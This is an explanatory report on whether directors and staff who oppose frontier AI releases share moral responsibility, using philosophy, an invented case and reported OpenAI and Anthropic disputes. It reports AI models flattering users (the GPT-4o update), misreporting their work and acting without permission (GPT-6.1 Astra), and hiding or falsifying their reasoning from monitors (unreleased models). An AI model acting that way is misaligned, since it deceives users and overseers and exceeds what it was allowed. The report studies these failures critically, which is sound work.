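# Moral Responsibility of Dissenting Insiders for Frontier AI Decisions

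## What does responsibility for a company's AI decision mean?

A dissenting insider is a director, executive or employee who opposes a decision their organisation makes. In the companies that build the most capable AI models, the most important decisions are whether to train a model, let staff use it and release it to the public. This report calls these frontier AI decisions. Whether the people who argued against such a decision share responsibility for its results is a question for moral philosophy, and partly for law.

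Suppose a director votes against releasing a model because she thinks it is dangerous. She loses the vote but stays on the board. The company releases the model, and people die as a result. Does she share responsibility for the deaths, given that she opposed the release but belonged to the board that approved it?

Assigning responsibility across the whole industry does not help much in judging a dissenting insider. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary accountability for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This identifies the company as responsible, but not which people inside it are responsible for what, or whether someone who objected is among them.

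### Who decides inside the company

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the company. The chief executive and other senior executives make most decisions about models, often on the advice of a committee that reviews the safety evidence before a release. Researchers and engineers build and train the models, and safety staff test them and write up the risks. Some of these people can stop a release, but most can only advise against it.

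Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also delay a release while safety concerns remain open, according to OpenAI (2025), and it seems to have tried to do so. The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The coalition takes this as the committee using its authority, but Kolter's wording leaves unclear whether the committee ordered the delays or only asked for them. Committee members also do not necessarily have a vote on the for-profit company's board. The OpenAI Foundation,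 the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, appointed Paul Christiano to that board and to the committee, but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The position of the safety staff is less clear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

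Release also comes late in a long sequence of decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On that view, letting a training run continue is a decision that someone makes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. An insider may therefore oppose a release after making several of the choices that led to it.

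Formal documents often assign responsibility only to a legal entity. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the section on allocating responsibility for risk management lists two companies in the group and one board of directors, but no individual.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a company's release committee has seven members and needs six present to hold a vote. It decides on releases, unlike OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations. The committee's papers on a new model include a warning that criminals could use it to break into hospital computer systems. The committee approves the release by five to two. Two months later, attackers use the model to shut down several hospitals, and patients die.

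Five people in the company opposed the release.

| Person | Position | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Director, on the committee | Voted no and stayed on the board |
| Ben | Safety executive, on the committee | Voted no, then ran the launch |
| Chloe | Researcher, no vote | Trained the model, objected in writing and kept working |
| Dev | Evaluator, no vote | Wrote the warning, which managers softened before the committee read it |
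| Elif | Engineer, no vote | Resigned a week before the release |

Dev originally wrote that attackers would probably succeed with the model's help, but the version in the committee's papers described misuse as possible. If Ana and Ben had both left the room, the five remaining members would have been one short of a quorum.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

People who argue about whether Ana or Chloe is responsible may mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separates several relations that "responsible" can stand for.

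Causal responsibility is the most general kind. A person has it if something they did was a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Chloe easily meets this test because the attackers used the model she trained, and her written objection does not change that. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply fault, though people readily take it to. NHS England advises those who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame.

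Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame. On Porter and colleagues' account, a blameworthy person must have been a cause of the outcome, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. The person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. An objection bears mostly on this last condition, since it is evidence that the objector did care. The causal condition matters just as much for dissenters. If Ana's conduct was not a cause of the release, she cannot be to blame for the deaths on this account, so her blameworthiness depends heavily on whether staying in her seat, or failing to block the vote, counts as a contribution.

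Porter and colleagues call this last kind of moral responsibility "accountability". The word has a more useful meaning in the study of organisations, where it means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it, whether or not one is to blame. A chief executive can be accountable for a release that was reasonable on the evidence but went badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a written record of who decided makes people answerable, but they become accountable only if the explanation can have consequences, such as a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction.

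Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In the common-law tort of negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. Crimes generally require a guilty act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. The law can also make an employer pay for its employees' torts, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The company might therefore have to pay for how Ben conducted the launch, while Ben pays nothing.

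These four mainly concern the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes retrospective responsibility, in which others judge a person for what she did, from prospective responsibility, the duties a person has to carry out. For an insider, the prospective kind is a duty to prevent harm or help repair it, and it often comes with a job. Porter and colleagues hold that a company should define such duties clearly, keep them achievable and not let them conflict. They write that an engineer should not have the task of delivering on time if that conflicts with a duty to make the product acceptably safe. By that standard, Ben's position was already flawed before anyone voted, because he had to both judge the launch and run it.

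Someone can have a duty to help repair harm even after leaving the company, and even if she was not at fault. Elif has left, and perhaps nobody can blame her for anything, but if she knows how the attackers got past the model's safeguards, she still has reason to tell the hospitals.

### When is somebody fit to be held responsible?

One can ask whether a person is a candidate for blame before asking whether they deserve it. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed three conditions for being a candidate: the agent faces a morally significant choice, has access to the evidence needed to judge the options, and has the control needed to act on that judgment. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) restates these as moral agency, relevant information and free choice, and treats them as jointly sufficient. Pettit and List devised the conditions largely to find out whether a company can be responsible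 in its own right, but the conditions apply equally well to the people inside it. Meeting them qualifies a person for praise as much as for blame.

Dev meets the first two conditions and fails the third, at least for the release. He knew more about the danger than anyone on the committee, but he had no vote, and other people decided what the committee would read.

The five members who voted yes are in nearly the opposite position. They had control, but they relied on a diluted warning. Whether that excuses them depends on whether they had *reasonable access* to the information, which is all List requires. If a member could have asked for Dev's original warning and had some reason to, not having read it is a poor excuse. It is a better excuse if the managers hid that they had edited the warning, and the question then becomes how responsible the managers are.

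The conditions for responsibility have to be applied to something specific. Whether Ana "had control", for example, depends on whether we mean control over her vote or over the release. She had full control over her vote and used it well, but she had only one of the seven votes on the release, and the other side had enough votes without her. Similarly, Chloe controlled her own work but not the committee's decision. The timing of her work also matters. If she trained the model before anyone proposed releasing it with weak safeguards, she may have lacked the evidence when she had the most control.

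Ben's case is easier to judge if we separate his two choices, how to vote and whether to run the launch. Once he lost the vote, the outcome was out of his hands. But when the company asked him to run the launch, he faced a new choice with a great deal morally at stake. He knew the objections because he had raised them, and he could have declined unless someone coerced him. He therefore meets all three conditions for being responsible for running the launch, whatever one says about his vote. This leaves open how far an objector who carries out a decision is complicit in it, meaning responsible through taking part in a wrong done by others.

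### Imposing a risk and causing a harm

The committee chose to risk patients' deaths, not to bring them about. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk likewise includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company can impose a risk of that size without the harm ever occurring.

A company that exposes people to risk may wrong them even if no harm follows. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) discusses a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Nearly everyone agrees that the man has wronged his neighbour, which suggests that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others.

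It is hard to say how much risk is too much. Making toast carries a minute chance of burning down the house next door, but nobody has a right that their neighbours give up toast. Smith sets out two problems with the obvious solution, a risk threshold. First, if the man picks at random from a hundred thousand six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the risk falls to one in 600,000, but the act still seems monstrous. Second, a threshold treats risks more leniently when they are spread across many people. If someone tips a toxic chemical into a river, each of a million people downstream may face only a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person is harmed is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Smith proposes measuring risk not only by probability but also by how far events would have to depart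 from their normal course for the harm to occur.

A widely used AI model resembles the river case much more than the revolver case. The added danger to any one hospital patient may be tiny while the chance that some patient dies is considerable, so the five who voted yes can't defend their vote by saying that they put no particular person at much risk. They might still say that the benefits justified the risk. They should be arguing about that, and the answer doesn't depend on whether an attack ever happens.

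Adar and Perry explain in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023) that people exposed to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk have no negligence claim unless they suffer actual damage. They think this rule should change. Under the current rule, a reckless release that causes no damage creates no liability in negligence, so the absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence that no one acted wrongly.

Two companies could make the same release on the same evidence, and by chance only one of the models might lead to deaths. Philosophers call this moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two common views that cannot both be right as they stand. Most people accept the Control Principle, under which a person is open to moral assessment only to the extent that what is being assessed depends on factors under that person's control. But most people also blame a driver with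 neglected brakes more if a child happens to be in the road.

Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, a careless driver who kills a child is responsible for more things than an equally careless driver who meets an empty road, but is not more to blame. Philosophers who accept moral luck in outcomes hold that the first driver is more to blame. Some experimental work favours Zimmerman's view. When Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery showed participants both outcomes together, the participants tended to blame the two agents equally. Participants who saw only one outcome blamed the agent more when the outcome was harmful, almost entirely because they thought that agent had been more negligent.

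Anyone who investigates a real AI disaster is in the second group's position, because they see only a bad outcome. The experiments suggest that they will overestimate how careless the decision was, which would be unfair to the five who voted yes. The same bias presumably makes the dissenters' warnings look wiser than they would have looked without a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a review to judge the decision, not the outcome, by asking whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. Zimmerman's distinction supports them on degree of blame, but the deaths still matter because they determine what there is to answer for and who needs help.

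Outcomes may also matter to the people involved, apart from whether they are to blame. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Others feel sorry for him, but they would find it strange if he felt only what a bystander feels. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret and noted that it can include a wish to make amends. Susan Wolf goes further and considers it a virtue to take more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice demands. Chloe could reasonably feel agent-regret about a model she trained, and offer to help the hospitals because of it, without conceding that she was to blame.

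## What has happened when insiders objected?

Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have objected in several of the ways people in the invented case did. Testers had doubts about a model before its release, as Dev did, and a researcher resigned, as Elif did. None of the cases below quite matches that of Ana, a director who loses a vote on a release and stays. The closest is that of OpenAI's board, which fired the chief executive in 2023 and had to reinstate him within days.

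### The OpenAI board and its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being candid with it. Staff and Microsoft, the lead investor, then successfully pressed the board to rehire him, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. The board was deciding who should run the company, not whether to release a model, but its distrust of Altman came partly from what he had told it, or failed to tell it, about safety reviews.

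Two of the reported disputes concern GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Another dispute concerned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which the directors were surprised to learn Altman personally owned. He said he did not benefit from it.

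Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the Indian test in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This board is presumably the joint committee under its proper name. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because she wanted the company to have reliable safety processes by the time the technology became more powerful. Under cross-examination she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

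In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She told an interviewer that after it came out, Altman started lying to other directors "to try and push me off the board" (Fortune, 2024). She said the board was already talking seriously about whether to fire him. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave the most specific evidence about a safety review, in a recorded deposition played in court. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model OpenAI was preparing to release did not need to go through the safety board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling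 the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. This is one person's account of a private conversation. She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", according to Techyes' *OpenAI Musk v Altman Mira Murati*, so it would be an exaggeration to call her a general critic of OpenAI's safety work.

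What happened to the model is less certain. Tokenfeed, a minor news site, says that Murati made sure the safety board reviewed it anyway. If so, her objection worked because she had the rank to insist on a review and checked what she had heard.

Murati had a part in both Altman's dismissal and his return. She reportedly sent the board and Altman memos questioning his management, and the board dismissed him soon afterwards. She then supported his return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. An insider who distrusts a leader can still think that removing him would do more damage than keeping him.

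The directors had more power than any other objector in this section because they could dismiss the chief executive, but they depended on Altman for some of what they knew about safety reviews. In terms of List's conditions for responsibility, they had control but lacked dependable information. Their control was also weaker than the company's formal rules implied, since staff and an investor could make them reverse their decision. Anyone judging whether a director could have stopped a release should therefore consider both what the rules allowed and whether others could have forced a reversal.

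Disagreement continued after Altman's return. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on aligning future models, left in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that it had neglected safety culture in favour of "shiny products". Later that month OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter came to chair. Altman was one of its first members (Fortune, 2024), so the chief executive initially helped advise the board on the safety of his own company's projects.

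### The GPT-4o update

Most objectors have much less power than a director. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

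The testers were experienced staff who spend time with each new model before launch to get a feel for its behaviour. OpenAI informally calls this work "vibe checks". Some of them had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares how users respond to the old and new versions, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

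OpenAI describes a choice between trusting these results and withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It writes that "we decided to launch the model" and that this was the wrong call. OpenAI does not name anyone who took part in the decision or say whether anyone argued for waiting.

The testers may not even count as dissenting insiders, because reporting that a model feels off is not the same as opposing its release. OpenAI also wrote its account a week after the launch, so hindsight probably makes the testers' remarks look more prophetic than they did beforehand. The people who decided have some excuse, because vague unease is weak evidence when the measurements look good. OpenAI's earlier choice not to include a sycophancy test in its launch process is harder to excuse, because by its own account staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for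 a while. With the right test, the testers would not have had to rely on a feeling to make their case.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress and not to block launches directly.

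### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that OpenAI made the decision because the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. However, it could finish difficult tasks with less human help than its predecessor.

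Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company's annual developer conference was the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), so it was an awkward time to have no new model. Jackson (2026) added in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Those signs make the stunt theory less plausible but don't rule it out.

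Internal concern prevailed here, but it is unclear whether anyone opposed it. The reports include Jain's explanation but not who made the final decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether any executive wanted to go ahead. If everyone agreed once the test results came in, the safety process worked without any dissent in the strict sense.

The comparison with GPT-4o is still useful. In 2026 the researchers had poor results on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want of it, whereas the testers in 2025 had an impression. OpenAI had also changed its procedures. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, it had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. The company may have learned from the sycophancy episode, but the dangers were also more obvious in 2026. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions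 and misreports what it did can cause more kinds of damage than a chatbot that flatters people, and the decision came after a summer of reports about AI systems acting out of control.

Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the safety failings. A researcher who opposed only the release of GPT-6.1 got what she wanted, but one who thought OpenAI should stop developing such models did not. Jackson thinks the decision about the release was right but that no private company should make it.

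### An executive who opposed a product and lost her post

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, opposed "adult mode", a plan Altman had announced in October 2025 to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. She warned that it would harm users' well-being and child safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (2026). OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

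OpenAI and Beiermeister disagree about why she was fired. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, OpenAI maintains that she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) quotes her as calling the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her in a statement, and TechSpot relays reports that the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The story first came from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The order of events fits both explanations, so an outsider can't tell from it which is true.

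In March 2026 OpenAI halted adult mode indefinitely and said it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). The halt gives some support to Beiermeister's view of the product, but it is not evidence about her dismissal. Adult mode was a product feature, so the dispute was not strictly about a frontier AI decision, but it could still affect such decisions. Staff who believed she lost her job for objecting would have a reason not to object to the next model, even if their belief was false.

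### Leaving and staying at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. His objection went beyond any one product or release. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself and surpasses people.

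In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it is under, though Coxon did not claim it was fake. He said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

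Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one.

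Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but may disagree about the company. Coxon said that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger endorsed the warning that AI could kill everyone, but he could do that and still think his employer is behaving as well as it can. Stanciuc suggests that Hubinger stayed because he found the argument about competitors good enough to keep working there. This is her interpretation, since the posts she quotes don't include his reasons for staying. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether it is a reason to leave or to stay.

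Coxon had no apparent power to stop anything at Anthropic, and his influence came from going public. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Two serving Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, but Coxon insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". His resignation makes that claim easier to believe than it would be from a current employee.

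Neither man's statement mentions a particular decision, such as a vote that somebody lost or the release of a model they thought Anthropic should have held back. This makes responsibility harder to assign than in Elif's case, because she resigned over one release. Coxon objects to a long series of decisions to continue training, some of which he took part in.

### Doubts about models that nobody has released

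In November 2026 similar doubts appeared among a larger group of insiders. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to Mills's (2026) Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

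Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. People with direct knowledge of the issue said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, denies that staff have these doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a delay in pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

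Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to some of its own staff. Letting staff use a dangerous model is also a frontier AI decision, so an employee who opposes release but accepts internal use has not avoided such decisions. In September the company's alignment lead, Hubinger, had already written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

These warnings come before the releases in question. If either company releases such a model and it causes a disaster, its executives will find it difficult to say that nobody could have foreseen the danger. In the invented case, the five members who voted yes might offer the excuse that they had read only a diluted warning. That excuse would be much weaker for executives who had also read about their own employees' fears in the news.

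### What the cases cannot show

Most of the people who supplied this evidence had something at stake. Murati and Campbell testified in a lawsuit brought by the founder of a competing company. Toner was defending her own decision. OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of the GPT-4o decision, and its head of safety systems explained why the company shelved GPT-6.1. Each had reasons to stress some facts over others, though that does not make any of them wrong, and the witnesses spoke under oath.

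People who fear for their jobs may speak only anonymously, so a reporter who refused anonymous sources would miss much of the dissent inside these companies. But readers of the Axios report can't tell how many of the two dozen sources were employees, how senior they were or whether they had raised their doubts with anyone who could act on them. They also can't tell what share of the staff agrees.

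These cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often objections succeed. An objection becomes public when someone resigns, sues, talks to a journalist or testifies, and people mostly do those things when they have lost. If a researcher persuades her manager to fix a model before release, the company has little reason to announce it. GPT-6.1 is an exception partly because OpenAI had planned to launch it within weeks. Kolter's two requests for delays came up in court testimony. The companies may therefore listen to dissenters more often than these cases suggest. They may also overrule them more often, since the public is no more likely to hear about an employee who loses an argument and keeps working than about one who wins.

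## If the company is responsible, what is left for its members?

OpenAI attributed the decision to launch its GPT-4o update only to "we", which may just be shorthand for a few executives. But on List and Pettit's theory of group agency, a company can literally make a decision and be to blame for it in its own right. If the company is to blame, its members might be less so. But a dissenter, as a member, might also share the company's blame for a decision she opposed.

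### How an organisation can be an agent

List counts something as an agent if it has beliefs and goals, and acts on those beliefs to pursue those goals. Even a thermostat arguably qualifies, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns on the heating to reach it. A group agent is an organisation that meets these conditions as a whole. An AI company plausibly does, because it has official findings about what its models can do, has aims, and trains and releases models accordingly.

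The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of this kind was only a metaphor. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that most industrial workers are. List concedes that this may be right about the working class, which has no procedure for making decisions, but he denies that it is right about firms. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals and beliefs. List argues that if a science can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have reason to think that the thing really has the property, unless other evidence defeats that reason. But he doesn't fully show that explaining a firm's behaviour requires ascribing goals and beliefs to it. Someone who knew every employee's beliefs and every internal rule might be able to explain a release without mentioning the company's goals,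 though nobody outside the company is ever in that position.

To be a fit target of blame under List's conditions for responsibility, a company must be a moral agent as well as an agent. He thinks a company can be one if its procedures let it judge right from wrong and act on that judgment. Hedahl (2013), in *The collective fallacy*, warns against taking a group's moral agency for granted, because people who are moral agents can act together intentionally without the group being one. Whether an AI company qualifies therefore depends on how it is organised. A company that assesses possible harm and lets the assessment stop a release has a much better claim to moral agency than one whose procedures respond only to revenue.

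### A release that every member opposes

The best-known argument that a group's decisions can differ from its members' views is about judgment aggregation, which means combining several people's judgments into one. Suppose a panel of three applies a written policy that the company releases a model if and only if the risk is below a set threshold, the safeguards work and the benefit justifies the remaining risk. The members vote on each condition, and the company follows the majority answers.

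| | Risk below threshold? | Safeguards work? | Benefit justifies remaining risk? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company, applying the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Each of the three members thinks the model fails a different test, so each opposes the release. But the model passes every test by two votes to one, so the company releases it.

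List works through the same pattern with three judges who must decide whether someone broke a contract. In the premise-based procedure, a group votes on the grounds and derives the verdict from the results, while in the conclusion-based procedure it votes only on the verdict. The conclusion-based procedure would give the panel a unanimous decision against release, but the panel would have trouble explaining that decision. If a regulator asked which test the model had failed, the panel could not name one, because for each test a majority would say the model had passed.

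A better voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved that, under modest conditions, no procedure can both follow the members' views on every issue and guarantee complete and consistent group judgments whatever the members believe. A group that wants to be consistent must sometimes depart from the majority view on an issue.

The gap between a group's views and its members' views can widen over time. Collins points out in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* that a group reasons partly from its own earlier decisions, which can lead it to conclusions that no current member holds. For example, an AI company's staff might be applying a risk threshold that different people set two years ago. They may all think it too lenient and still find that a model passes.

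This example proves that a company *can* do what none of its decision-makers favours, but it is poor evidence that AI companies often do. It depends on a rule that turns findings into a release without anyone reviewing the result, whereas OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In the invented case of the hospital attacks, too, five committee members wanted the release and voted for it. If there is too little blame in that case, it must be because the five have excuses.

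### The ferry disaster and the missing blame

Pettit's main example of such a shortfall is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An official inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards, and that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected it from top to bottom. Yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. The law required a liable individual to be found first, and without one the general sloppiness counted for little. List writes that the law in effect treated the sinking as a natural disaster or bad luck.

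Pettit calls the difference a deficit in the accounting books and expects such deficits to be common. Members of an organisation may be blamelessly ignorant of the harm, may reasonably believe that their own part makes no difference, or may act under pressure. People in the invented case could offer all of these excuses. The five who voted yes had read a softened warning. Chloe, the researcher who trained the model, had no vote on its release. Ben, who voted no and then ran the launch, could say that his employer expected it of him. If each excuse partly succeeds, the blame that remains may look small beside the deaths of several patients.

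If the members' blame seems to fall short of the harm, it doesn't follow that the company must be to blame for the rest. List says so clearly, although he believes in corporate responsibility. We could judge the individuals more strictly, or it may just be an unfortunate fact that some harms involve less blame than they seem to warrant. If an unforeseeable crush in a town centre injures people and nobody behaved badly, the crowd isn't to blame either. The real argument for blaming the company is that, unlike the crowd, it had a procedure for making decisions and could have decided otherwise. The shortfall mainly gives us a reason to care whether that argument works.

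Pettit argues that a company and one of its employees can both control the same act, because the group programs for the act and the members implement it. To program for an act is to arrange things so that somebody or other will do it. Collins gives the example of a team of lifeguards with assigned roles and back-ups. The team makes sure that the boat reaches the water, because if Sandra doesn't drag it there, Sandy will, but it does not determine which of them does. In the same way, once the release committee had approved the model, the company made it very likely that someone would run the launch. Ben ran it, and he could have refused.

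On Pettit's view, the company is responsible for setting up the launch and Ben is responsible for carrying it out. Because they did different things, blaming both is not double counting, and the company's guilt does not reduce Ben's.

### Designers, members, enactors and authorisers

Pettit distinguishes three roles in which an individual can share responsibility for what a group does. A designer helps to set up the group or its procedures, and Pettit later widened this role to include people who keep the group going by staying in it. An enactor carries out the group's decisions or, as a negative enactor, could have blocked or challenged a decision and did not. Third, a person can be responsible simply as a member of a group that did wrong.

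Enactors are more or less responsible depending on their importance and influence. But all members share equally in what the group as a whole is responsible for, even those who had little to do with it.

In 2007 Pettit wrote that "continuing, nonprotesting members" would be complicit in what the group did, which suggests that those who protest are not. In a 2009 reply to critics, he said that including the word "nonprotesting" had been a mistake, or at any rate misleading. On his revised account, protest can keep a member from being a negative enactor, but she still bears the same share as every other member.

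He argues that this is fair because membership brings some influence, however slight. He imagines a block of flats whose residents may object to the management committee's plans. Even a resident who never opens the letter inviting objections has played a part in letting a plan go through. A hired hand with no possible influence would not be a member in this sense. But Pettit thinks the ferry's deckhands may well have been members, since they could perhaps have warned the managers or raised safety at a union meeting. By that standard, many employees of AI companies are members too. OpenAI's staff had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, yet they helped reverse it.

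The defence is only partly convincing. If people share the blame because they had influence, it is odd that those with unequal influence should share it equally, and odder still that someone who used all her influence against the release should get no credit for it. Pettit replies that the equal share only reflects the group's responsibility, and that without it people could do harm together and nobody would have to answer for it. That is a good reason for making Ana, the director who voted no, help to explain the release and put things right, but a much weaker reason for thinking she deserves blame. Membership may therefore be enough for accountability but not for blameworthiness, though Pettit himself means something closer to blame.

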